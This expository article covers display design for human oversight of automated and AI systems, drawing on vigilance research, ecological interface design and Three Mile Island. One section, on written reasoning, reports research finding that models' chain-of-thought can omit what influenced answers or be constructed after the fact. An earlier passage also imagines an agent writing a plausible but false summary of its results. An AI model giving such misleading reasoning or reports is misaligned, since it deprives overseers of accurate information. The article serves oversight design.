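# Display design for human monitoring of automated and learned systems

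## What a monitoring display is for and why people miss problems

A monitoring display is the screen or panel through which a person follows a machine that does most of its work without help. Examples include the panels in a nuclear power station's control room, the cockpit displays that pilots watch while the autopilot flies, and a web page that lists what an AI agent has done so far. (An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools.) The person watching, called the overseer, has the job of noticing when the machine goes wrong and acting on it. Overseers usually see only the readings, drawings and messages that a designer chose, not the process itself, so the designer largely decides which problems they can notice.

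Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy) defines it as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) identifies such jobs in chemical plants, ships, urban rail, deep-sea robots, factories and the monitoring of hospital patients. Mistakes in these jobs can have serious consequences, and the person has to take in a lot of information quickly and draw complicated inferences from it.

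A person overseeing a system has to notice problems, diagnose them and fix them. If a cooling tank is slowly losing water, for example, someone has to notice that the level is wrong, find out whether a valve, a pipe or the gauge itself is at fault, and then repair it. Diagnosis and repair can draw on manuals, colleagues and extra instruments, because by then people know there is something to look for. Noticing depends much more on what is on the screen, and the other two steps can't begin until it happens. The design of monitoring displays therefore deals mainly with helping people notice problems.

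### The conditions for oversight

A good display is only one of the things an overseer needs. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar where computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers tried to settle what human oversight of AI is. Their definition resembles supervisory control: people monitor a task that an AI system supports, usually while it runs, and intervene in order to reduce the risks sufficiently. Whether this works depends, in their account, on four conditions:

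- Epistemic access: the overseer can find out the relevant facts about the situation.
- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what comes of it.
- Self-control, which presumably means that overseers can govern their own attention and conduct.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer actually wants to do what the role requires.

A display mainly gives the overseer epistemic access. It can help a little with causal power, for instance by putting a stop button within reach, but it cannot give the overseer permission to press the button or a reason to care. The list of conditions rests on conceptual argument, not experiment, so it is best used as a checklist of ways oversight can fail. It does not show how much each condition matters. The seminar's group on human factors (the study of how people work with machines) described the familiar difficulties of attention, workload and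 bias as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". If the group is right, decades of research on radar operators and pilots also apply to people who watch AI systems.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In that research, a hit is a problem that the overseer reports, and a miss is one that the overseer doesn't report. A false alarm is a report of a problem that does not exist. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain a problem.

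The table shows 1,000 cases with a base rate of 1 percent. The share of misses comes from an experiment on rare targets, described below, but the number of false alarms is invented for the example.

| | Overseer reports a problem | Overseer reports nothing | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a problem | 7 hits | 3 misses | 10 |
| There is no problem | 40 false alarms | 950 correct silences | 990 |
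| Total | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

This overseer catches 7 of the 10 problems, a hit rate of 70 percent, and raises a false alarm in 40 of the 990 sound cases, about 4 percent. The overall score is 957 right out of 1,000. Someone who slept through the whole shift would have scored 990. When problems are rare, overall accuracy is close to worthless as a measure of oversight. (Rarity also makes most of the 47 reports false, which causes a good deal of trouble for alarms.)

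An overseer who reports problems on weaker evidence will have a higher hit rate but also more false alarms, without seeing any better. *Beyond detection rate* criticises research on prolonged watching for relying on detection rates, because these mix up what people can see with how ready they are to report it. Testers can measure the two separately, and the distinction matters for nearly all of the evidence on why people miss problems.

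### Attention declines over a watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the job. A pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps around a blank face, and participants had to report when it occasionally jumped a double step. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

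Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline in performance, and Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the methods he tested. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. A telephone message urging people to try harder sharply improved performance when it arrived. A second board showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, where participants had been told to expect more signals, but this made no difference. Telling people in advance that a period is important apparently helps little.

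The size of the loss depends on the signal. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss for static signals was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced bigger losses, a difference he attributed to tired eyes. He harshly criticized the studies because few had properly established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so the starting point of the decline was often a guess.

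Researchers have also long disagreed about what declines, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of this dispute. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, they may see as well as before but demand more evidence before reporting a signal, or they may simply stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish in the data from the first two combined. Reviews in the 1970s mostly favoured the second explanation. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of discrimination in the vast majority of conditions. Later work has challenged that result, partly because participants in these experiments raise so few false alarms that estimates of discrimination are unreliable.

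Two findings in this literature are probably more useful to a designer than the dispute itself. Raja Parasuraman reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and found that discrimination declined only when events came quickly and the viewer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. The pooled data of 1995 showed declines in other conditions too, but his finding is still a reason to show the normal value next to the current one, so that the viewer doesn't have to remember it. Donald Broadbent concluded from the work of his time that detections did not decline when the signal stayed in view. A reading that jumps and returns to normal within a second is therefore a bad way to show a fault unless the screen keeps a trace of it.

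### Rare problems are easier to miss

People can miss rare problems even when the evidence stays on the screen. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target. When they cut the share of pictures that contained one from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 percent to 30 percent, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. In searches of this kind, the picture commonly stays up until the viewer decides to move on. Targets can also be very rare in real work. Screening mammography in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

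Expertise does not seem to protect people from missing rare targets. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. They describe a leading explanation in which people who seldom find a target come to want more evidence before reporting one, and also give up each search sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) put more weight on wandering attention. They compared searches for targets that appeared in 10 percent and in 50 percent of cases, with 60 participants from the general public. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, since a clearer picture helps people who are hesitant to report a target more than people whose attention has drifted.

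In a driving experiment by Song and Wolfe that Caruso and colleagues describe, viewers missed a larger share of road hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers. This may be because repeated confirmation that nothing was there teaches people that there is never anything there. An overseer whose every check ends in confirmation that all was well is in the same position, though that is not a good reason to hide the outcomes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn and hard to mitigate.

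### People lose track of work they no longer do

Radar operators and radiologists do the searching themselves, but people who oversee automation have handed the task over, which adds another difficulty. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor automation while they did other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, an effect the researchers called complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well in both cases.

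In real life an overseer may meet only one failure in a career, unlike in experiments with repeated failures. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested this case using a flight simulation with three tasks: keeping on track, managing fuel and watching the engines. Participants who did all three at once were worse at catching a single failure of the automation than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught it in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10. People who only had to monitor the simulation did equally well early and late, but a separate group with a simple watching task got worse over time. Having a single job is therefore not a complete safeguard if the job is dull enough.

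The two studies suggest that designers should assume the overseer has other things to do, because people usually automate a task to be relieved of it. The display then has to reveal problems to someone who glances at it between other jobs, and help that person catch up. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues warn in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* that automation may reduce pilots' awareness of the system and their ability to return to manual flying. The situation is worse when automation degrades without any outward sign, a case that Tan et al. discuss, because overseers busy with their own task then have to infer from a few scattered errors that the system has become less reliable.

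### Events that nobody anticipated

Everything so far assumes that the evidence of a problem is somewhere on the screen. Whether it is depends on what the designer expected to go wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort events by who has met or foreseen them:

- Familiar events happen often, and operators have the skill to deal with them from experience.
- Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, but the designers thought of them and supplied a procedure, an automatic controller or some other aid.
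- Unanticipated events are rare and the designers did not think of them either, so operators have to improvise.

In a plant, a routine change of output would be a familiar event, and the failure of a main pump would be an anticipated one. Unanticipated events are difficult to design for because nobody can give a proper example of one in advance. Designers usually decided what a control room should show by picking a set of accidents and working out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. This leaves out any accident not in the set. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an official task force acknowledged that the events used as the basis for a design are representative scenarios and do not cover everything that can happen.

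Researchers at Denmark's Risø laboratory, in the programme from which Rasmussen's work grew, reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents. They traced the errors that caused accidents to unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen, or could not have. In normal running, experienced operators could often make up for a poor interface. A sample of accidents shows where the serious harm came from, but it does not give the odds of failure because it leaves out the times when operators met something unforeseen and coped. Tidy layouts and clear labels help against slips, such as pressing the wrong button by mistake, but they do much less for an operator who has misunderstood what is happening.

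Vicente and Rasmussen propose to start from the other end and describe what holds while the system works properly. A plant obeys physical laws, and its builders gave it a structure and a purpose, so certain relations between its variables must hold. They call these relations constraints. For the cooling tank, if $V$ is the volume of water and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the measured flows in and out, then

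$$\frac{dV}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}.$$

A leak breaks this equation whether the cause is corrosion, a bad weld or something that has never happened before. An overseer who can see the relation can therefore notice a leak that nobody predicted. The display needs all three measurements, but it does not have to show the cause. Designers can overlook a constraint just as they can overlook an accident, but they have a much better chance of listing how a plant should work than of listing every way it could fail. They can do this systematically with methods such as the abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts.

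This reasoning suits an automated system, which follows rules its designers wrote. An autopilot's engineers know which mode should produce which behaviour, and they can state what ought to be true at each moment. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from training on data, which adjusts a very large number of internal values until the results are good enough but produces no complete written specification. The engineers can inspect every value and still have no list of relations that must hold among them when the system is working as intended. They also have less basis for saying which failures they have anticipated.

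Some constraints can still be checked from outside the system, by looking at the work it does. If an AI agent has permission to change files in only one folder, a change anywhere else is a visible breach, whatever led the agent to make it. But a display that checks only permissions would show nothing wrong if the agent stayed within them and then wrote a plausible but false summary of its results.

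## Deciding what information the display must contain

A display can reveal a problem only if it includes the information that the problem would affect. For example, an overseer who sees only an agent's permissions can't detect a false summary, because the display doesn't let them compare the summary with the work. Designers therefore have to decide what information to include before they consider charts and colours.

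Control rooms traditionally gave every sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, show the problem with this by imagining someone who has to tie a shoe with a pair of robot arms, without seeing the shoe. Fifteen meters give the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. Even if every number were correct, it would be very hard to work out from them that a lace had snapped. Plant operators have the same difficulty, and often a worse one, because some of the quantities that matter most, such as the energy stored in a tank, may have no sensor of their own. A display with one indicator per sensor leaves those quantities out.

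### The argument from broken constraints

Vicente and Rasmussen argued in 1992 for a different rule, which they derived in steps:

1. While a plant works properly, its constraints hold, such as the balance between a tank's flows and its volume.
2. A fault changes the plant's structure or the way it functions, so at least one constraint stops holding. Detecting a fault therefore amounts to detecting a broken constraint.
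3. Operators can tell that a constraint has broken only if they have every variable in it. If they know a tank's inflow and level but not its outflow, a level that rises too slowly could mean a leak or just an open outlet.
4. Nobody knows beforehand which constraint a fault will break.
5. The display must therefore cover every constraint that matters to the plant's goals, and show every variable in each of them.

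Not every fault breaks a constraint that an operator can observe. A seized spare pump disturbs nothing until someone tries to start it. Two faults can also hide each other, though this is presumably rare. For example, if a tank loses 1 litre a second through a crack while its inflow meter reads 1 litre a second too low, the readings still balance.

Vicente and Rasmussen caution that making information available does not guarantee that operators will attend to it or interpret it correctly. A wall of 500 separate numbers could contain everything their argument requires and still be useless to someone who glances at it between other jobs. Operators need the required information to notice an unforeseen fault, but the values must also be drawn and arranged in a way that helps operators attend to them and interpret them correctly.

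A display with known gaps should mark them, because people may otherwise treat what it shows as the whole problem. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people estimated the chances of different failures from a branching diagram of possible causes. When the diagram lacked some of the causes, people tended to ignore them. Telling people to consider causes outside the diagram reduced this error but did not eliminate it, and technical experts made it too. In a study of management decisions by Smith, people given a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people given none, apparently because they took the diagram to be complete.

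A designer could also start from the operators' tasks and ask what information each one requires. Mitchell and Miller's operator function model works this way. It breaks the operator's functions into tasks and then into single actions. This approach suits work that people can plan in advance, and probably produces a shorter list of required information. But nobody can list the tasks for an unforeseen event, so Vicente and Rasmussen regard the two approaches as complementary.

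### The five levels of the abstraction hierarchy

Vicente and Rasmussen use the abstraction hierarchy to find the constraints. For anything at one level, the level above gives its purpose and the level below describes how it works. The number of levels can vary, but five have proved useful for process control. Their 1990 paper applies these five levels to DURESS, a simulated plant that heats water. Two feedwater streams supply two reservoirs. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting the demand for water from each.

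| Level | What it describes | In the water-heating plant | Values to display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Deliver enough water at the right temperature | Demand and temperature for each reservoir, with their targets |
| Abstract function | Flows and stores of mass and energy | Water and heat entering, staying in and leaving each reservoir | Rates in and out, amounts stored |
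| Generalized function | The standard processes that produce those flows | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water | Flow in each branch, rate of heating |
| Physical function | The components, their settings and connections | Pumps, valves, heaters and reservoirs | Valve and heater settings, pumps on or off |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The layout of the equipment | Relative positions of parts and pipes |

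To fill in such a table, the analyst starts with what the owners want from the plant and asks how the plant achieves it, repeating the question until the answers are pieces of equipment. The analyst then works back up from each piece of equipment, asking why it is there. If a component has no apparent purpose, the analyst has often overlooked one. For example, a drain valve doesn't help supply hot water, but someone needs it for safe maintenance. Finally, the analyst writes down the relations that must hold at each level and lists every variable in them. Some of these relations come from laws of nature, and others come from the design of the equipment, the purposes themselves, company policy, or the law.

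The links between levels also expose side effects. The temperature $T$ of the water in a reservoir depends on the stored energy $E$ and the volume $V$:

$$T = \frac{E}{\rho\, c_p V},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water and $c_p$ its specific heat capacity (the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree). An operator who adds cold water to meet demand will therefore also lower the temperature, however the engineers arrange the pipes. A second side effect comes from a choice they did make. Either stream can feed either reservoir, which allows one stream to take over if the other fails, but a change to one reservoir's supply may also disturb the other's. A plain diagram of the pipes shows the shared streams and gives no hint of the link between volume and temperature.

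Faults spread upwards through the levels. A leak in a reservoir disturbs the storage of water, then the balances of mass and energy, and eventually the supply to customers. An overseer can follow the same links downwards to find a fault without examining all ten controls. If the temperature is wrong, the overseer first checks whether the volume or the stored energy has changed unexpectedly. If it is the energy, the overseer compares the energy entering with the energy leaving. If the fault is in the energy entering, the only possible causes left are the heater and the feedwater.

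Some evidence suggests that people already work like this. Researchers recorded professional troubleshooters and nuclear plant operators solving problems, and could map what these people did onto the levels. In most such studies, people started with general functions and then narrowed down to details. This is fairly weak support, since a flexible scheme of levels will fit many kinds of reasoning. Vicente and Rasmussen claim only that the hierarchy is a plausible account of how people solve problems.

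The method depends on engineers understanding what they have built, because they cannot enter an unknown constraint in the table. Some variables also have no practical sensor, although engineers can sometimes calculate them from others. A fault may also involve a property that nobody thought relevant, such as the tension in the shoelace. The 1990 paper argues that designers can and should judge a display's content by analysis and use experiments only to settle its form. Analysis is a reasonable way to decide whether outflow belongs in a water balance. But the 1992 paper concedes that sensors are noisy and models inexact, so readings always deviate slightly from the constraints, even in normal operation. Experiments are needed to find out how well operators cope with these deviations.

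### A leak with every reading in range

A small example shows how a constraint can expose a fault that no single reading reveals. A tank with a floor area $A$ of 2 square metres takes in 8 litres of water a second and lets out 6. Its level $h$ should therefore rise at a rate of

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}}{A} = \frac{0.008 - 0.006}{2} = 0.001 \text{ metres per second},$$

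or 60 millimetres a minute. The gauge shows a rise of only 30. At that rate the tank is gaining 1 litre a second instead of 2, so 1 litre a second has gone missing.

Both flows and the water level are within their usual ranges. The level is rising, so a low-water alarm would not sound as long as the inflow continued. The fault appears only when someone compares the three readings. Control engineers call the difference between the expected and observed values a residual, and they have long built automatic fault detectors around it. Vicente and Rasmussen prefer to let operators see the mismatch and diagnose it themselves. A display can easily do both by showing the missing litre next to the three readings used to calculate it.

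The missing litre need not be on the floor, since a faulty instrument would produce the same mismatch. An operator can separate the likely causes by closing first the outlet and then both valves, and watching the gauge each time:

| Cause | Gauge with outlet closed and inflow meter at 8 litres a second | Gauge with both valves closed |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, for comparison | Rises 240 mm a minute | Steady |
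| Leak of 1 litre a second | Rises 210 mm a minute | Falls 30 mm a minute |
| Inflow meter reads 1 litre a second too high | Rises 210 mm a minute | Steady |
| Outflow meter reads 1 litre a second too low | Rises 240 mm a minute | Steady |
| Level gauge shows half of every change | Rises 120 mm a minute | Steady |

Instrument error limits how small a leak the balance can expose. Suppose each flow meter is accurate to 1 percent and each level reading to 1 millimetre. Over one minute these errors could add up to about 0.2 litres a second, enough to hide a leak of 0.1 litres a second but not one of 1 litre a second. Measuring over a longer period reduces the effect of the level gauge's error, but not the effect of a flow meter that always reads slightly high. With these meters, a leak of up to 0.14 litres a second, or about 500 litres an hour, could go unseen indefinitely. The display should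 show this margin, or overseers will investigate residuals caused only by measurement error and learn to ignore the rest.

Both tests in the table assume that a valve closes when the operator tells it to.

### Where each value comes from

Two numbers on a screen can look identical and deserve very different amounts of trust. It helps to sort displayed values by their origin:

- A measured value comes from an instrument that responds to the thing itself, such as a flow meter in the outlet pipe.
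- A commanded value is an instruction that somebody or something has sent, such as the signal to close the outlet valve.
- A computed value is the result of a calculation on other values, such as the volume of water worked out from the level and the floor area.
- A self-reported value is the system's own account of what it did, why it did it or how it turned out. An AI agent's statement that it has saved a file is an example.

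Each kind of information can be wrong for different reasons. Instruments break or drift. A command can accurately record what someone sent even if nothing happened in response. Computed values include any errors in their inputs or formula. A self-report may be wrong for the same reason the work is wrong, as when an agent reports three items in a shopping cart that holds two.

The DURESS display lets the operator compare commands with measurements by showing each valve's setting next to the flow in the same pipe. If the valve is set open and the flow is zero, something is blocking the pipe, and the operator can see this without a special alarm for blockages.

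### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but failed to close when the pressure fell, and the reactor began to lose cooling water through it. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators relied on the light, believed that the valve had closed and did not heed other indications. The reactor kept losing water for more than two hours.

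The same valve had stuck open about a year earlier, and the President's Commission notes that the light was a response to that incident. The light was meant to reveal exactly this failure, but it displayed the command sent to the valve instead of a measurement of the valve's position.

A genuine measurement also misled the operators. They judged how much water the cooling system held by the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates the system's pressure. Vicente and Rasmussen explain that this rule of thumb worked while the system was in its usual state. Once the water began to boil and pockets of steam formed, the level no longer indicated the total, and the operators did not know that the rule had this limit. The emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators feared that the system was filling up completely and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less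 than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

Something similar had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, but the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and they closed off the valve after about 20 minutes. Vicente and Rasmussen's remedy is to display the underlying constraint. Whether water boils depends on both its pressure and its temperature, so the control room should have let operators see directly that the coolant had reached its boiling point. If people use a reading to infer something else, the display must also include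 the information they need to tell when that inference no longer holds.

The light was the operators' main reason for believing that the valve had closed, but nobody knows whether a better light would have changed the outcome. The Commission also blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and the failure of the manufacturer and the regulator to pass on earlier warnings. In the control room, more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments ran off the end of their scales, leaving the operators without readings they needed.

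Engineers soon looked for ways to check such valves directly. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored work on microphone-like sensors mounted on the outside of the valve or nearby pipes to detect the noise of escaping steam. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests on six common types of safety and relief valve under simulated plant conditions. The sound was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut, which left little doubt about whether the valve was open. Such a sensor responds to the escape of steam, which is what operators most need to know about. A switch on the valve's moving parts would also be a real measurement, but it could indicate "shut" while steam leaked past.

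The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made this a general requirement. According to the NRC's *Task II.D, Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*, its action plan after the accident called for every holder of an operating licence, and every applicant, to indicate relief and safety valve position in the control room. The indication has to be direct, and the NRC's *References and Guidance* lists the corresponding paragraph of the federal regulations under the heading "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position".

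### Written reasoning as display content

AI agents often work through a task step by step in writing before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It is a self-report that is particularly hard to check, although it seems ideal for a monitoring display because it is in plain language and appears to give the agent's reasons. An overseer can compare a claim about saved files with the contents of the folder, but no instrument directly reads out the agent's reasons.

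Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. A common test is to add a hint about the answer to the question and look for cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. If the reasoning never mentions the hint in those cases, the text omits something that influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues in 2023, and Chen and colleagues in 2025, found such omissions frequently. Chen's group tried six kinds of hint.

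*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. In some cases, the model produced a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, but a different computation had led to its output. This discrepancy could be seen only in the trace, not in the model's text. These were particular cases in one model that is now old, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often it occurs in current agents.

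Written reasoning can also mislead an overseer about when a model reached its answer. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, and they call such text "performative". An overseer watching it appear on the screen would think the model was still deciding.

More encouragingly, work in 2025 by Emmons and colleagues, and by Von Arx and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR, indicates that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. A model that can't do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results will leave much of the calculation in its written reasoning. Levy and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest treating the text more as part of the model's working state than as a message to a reader, a bit like figures on scrap paper, which can be very informative even if the person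 wrote them without meaning to explain anything.

How far an overseer can rely on an agent's written reasoning therefore depends on whether the agent needed to write it to solve the problem, and this may change as models improve. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* points out that a stronger model can often solve a problem internally and write a plausible explanation afterwards. Larger models also reasoned less faithfully in some earlier tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with the structure of the reasoning. A display can't sensibly carry a label such as "reasoning 90 percent reliable", because a figure from one set of tasks may not hold for the next. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* observes that most methods in this research judge a whole response or a whole model, whereas an overseer reads individual steps and wants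 to know which of them mattered.

One way to check a model's stated reason is to change the factor the model gave as decisive and run it again. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a version of this test. Suppose an agent chooses supplier A over supplier B and gives A's earlier delivery date as the deciding factor. If testers swap the two dates, the agent should choose B. If it still chooses A, the delivery date probably did not decide the choice. The test needs extra runs and a task that people can safely repeat, so it is better suited to checking a sample of an agent's decisions than to checking each one as it happens.

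This suggests showing the agent's written reasoning to help the overseer decide which actions to inspect. If the reasoning includes a plan to do something outside the task, the overseer has a good reason to check the actions that follow. The overseer learns much less from reasoning that looks sensible, because the evidence shows that written reasoning often omits influences on the answer. It should never be the only support on the screen for a claim about what the agent has done.

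### Labelling sources and adding an independent check

Designers can apply the lessons of the relief valve to every value on the list that the abstraction hierarchy produces:

1. Trace the value back from the screen to its origin, and record whether it is measured, commanded, computed or self-reported. Wiring diagrams and program code are better evidence for this than the existing labels, which may be wrong.
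2. Word the label so that it claims no more than the source supports. "Close signal sent" would have been a true label for the light at Three Mile Island. For an agent, "Agent reports file saved" is true in cases where "File saved" is not.
3. For each commanded or self-reported value on which a goal depends, find a measurement of the result. The further along the chain of effects it lies, the more failures it will catch: a sensor that hears steam covers a jammed valve, a cut cable and a leaking seal.
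4. Ask what single failure could make both values wrong together. Two gauges on one faulty power supply are not independent, and neither are an agent's closing message and a progress file that the same agent wrote. A separate program that reads the folder is a better check.
5. Put the two values side by side and show whether they agree, allowing for delay and for measurement error. A valve that takes ten seconds to close should not count as a fault after two.
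6. Give the time of each reading, and show plainly when a reading is missing or beyond the instrument's scale. An old value that stays on the screen looks just like a steady one.
7. Where no independent check exists, mark the value as unverified. This will apply to nearly everything an agent writes about its own reasons.

The added instruments and programs can also fail, and each one takes up space and attention, so it makes sense to start with the values that would do the most damage if they were wrong. For an agent that moves money, the first check should probably compare the payments it reports with the bank's record of the account.

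## Choosing how to draw values, changes and differences

Once designers know which values an overseer needs, they have to choose the visible property that will represent each one (its visual encoding). A flow of 60 litres a second can appear as the height of a bar, the angle of a needle, the size of a circle or a shade of blue. People read some of these encodings much more accurately than others.

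### How accurately people read different encodings

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, aimed to replace the rules of thumb then used to design graphs. In one experiment, 55 people looked at 50 bar charts, each with two marked bars or segments, and judged at a glance what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In some charts, both marked parts stood on the same baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In others, the marked parts were upper segments of stacked bars, which started at different heights, so people had to compare lengths. In another experiment, 54 people saw sets of five numbers as bar charts and as pie charts, and judged what percentage each smaller value was of the largest. The researchers excluded a few people who had not followed the instructions, leaving 51 in each experiment.

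| Experiment | Typical error when judging position | Typical error with the other encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Position and length | 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points | Length: 5.0 to 6.5 percentage points |
| Position and angle | 1.9 percentage points | Angle: 3.9 percentage points |

The figures in the table are averages taken on a logarithmic scale and converted back to percentage points. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the two experiments set different tasks. Errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as those for position, and errors for angle were about twice as large as those for position. (The paper calls the factor of 2.5 "250% larger", but it is 150 percent larger.) Errors of more than about 16 percentage points were 5.3 times as common with length as with position, and 7.3 times as common with angle. These gross misreadings probably matter more to an overseer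 than a small loss of precision. People with technical training did no better than people without it.

Cleveland and McGill also proposed a ranking of encodings, from most to least accurate:

1. Position along a common scale, such as dots or bar tops above one baseline
2. Position along separate but identical scales
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

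Their two experiments tested only a small part of this list, and they based the rest on earlier research into perception and their own trials with graphs. They left out hue (red or green, for example) because hues have no obvious order from small to large, which makes them better suited to categories.

Later experiments have mostly supported the ranking. *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (Heer and Bostock, 2010) repeated the task online with 50 people for each chart. People again judged position more accurately than length, although they judged length more accurately than in 1984. The study also added pie charts and circles. People judged angle at least as accurately as length, and circles least accurately, which is consistent with the ranking. Cleveland and McGill's follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, ranked length ahead of angle, with area last, and found that accuracy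 also depended on the distance between the things people compared. The order in the middle of the list is therefore uncertain, but position at the top and area near the bottom look fairly secure.

These results are averages, and individuals differ a lot. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues collected 1,200 judgements from each of 109 people, using bar charts, stacked bars, pie charts and bubble charts. Bars were best on average, but 20 to 25 percent of people consistently did better with another chart type. Fewer than 40 percent did best with bars and second best with pies, the usual order. The expected difference between two people was 1.5 to 3 percentage points, compared with only 1 to 1.5 points between the pie, bubble and stacked-bar charts. A designer who doesn't know who will use a display should still start by showing values as positions, but a plant with a crew of twelve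 could test each member.

The ranking may also not apply to the overseer's task. People in these experiments estimated proportions, and overseers seldom need to know that one flow is 57 percent of another. Davis and colleagues cite work by Hollands and Spence in which the ranking did not explain how well people could tell which of two quantities was larger. They also cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which the ranking failed when people compared the averages of several values. Cleveland and McGill assumed that encodings people read more accurately would also help them see patterns. This is plausible, but they offered it as a premise and supported it with examples.

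### Why doubled areas do not look doubled

Errors with area are partly systematic. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed that the perceived size $p$ of something follows a power law,

$$p = k a^{\alpha},$$

where $a$ is its actual size, $k$ is a constant and the exponent $\alpha$ depends on what people are judging. When they compare two sizes the constant drops out:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

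If perceived size is actual size raised to an exponent, an exponent of 1 means that something twice as large looks twice as large. Cleveland and McGill cite a review of many experiments in which the exponent tended to be close to 1 for length, below 1 for area and lower still for volume. If the exponent for area is 0.7, a circle with twice the area looks only $2^{0.7} \approx 1.6$ times as large, and a 10 percent rise in a flow drawn as the circle's area would look like a rise of about 7 percent.

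Drawing the radius in proportion to the value produces the opposite error, because a doubled value gets four times the area and looks about 2.6 times as large. A designer could try to correct the scale by giving a doubled value 2.7 times the area, which would look doubled at an exponent of 0.7. But the exponent varies between people and with the instructions they receive, so a correction that suits one overseer would mislead another.

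People may also be comparing the sides of shapes instead of their areas. That could explain why Heer and Bostock found that comparisons of rectangles were least accurate when both were squares. A square with half the area of another has sides 71 percent as long, so someone who goes by the sides will be far off. Area is acceptable for a rough impression, such as which of thirty tanks is the biggest, but it's a poor choice for a value that has to stay within 5 percent of a target.

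### Drawing a value so that a problem stands out

A reading of 72 means little unless the overseer knows what it should be, so the scale should show the normal range and the limits. The overseer can then see whether the marker is inside the normal range without having to remember what that range is.

Drawing the full scale around a bar also makes small differences near a limit easier to see. Cleveland and McGill explain this with Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference people can reliably detect is proportional to the size of what they are comparing. If two tanks are 92 and 94 percent full, the filled parts of their bars differ by about 2 percent, which is hard to see. Frames that end at 100 percent also show the empty parts, which are 8 and 6 percent of the scale, and the second is a quarter smaller than the first. The empty part is also what the overseer cares about if the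 danger is an overflow.

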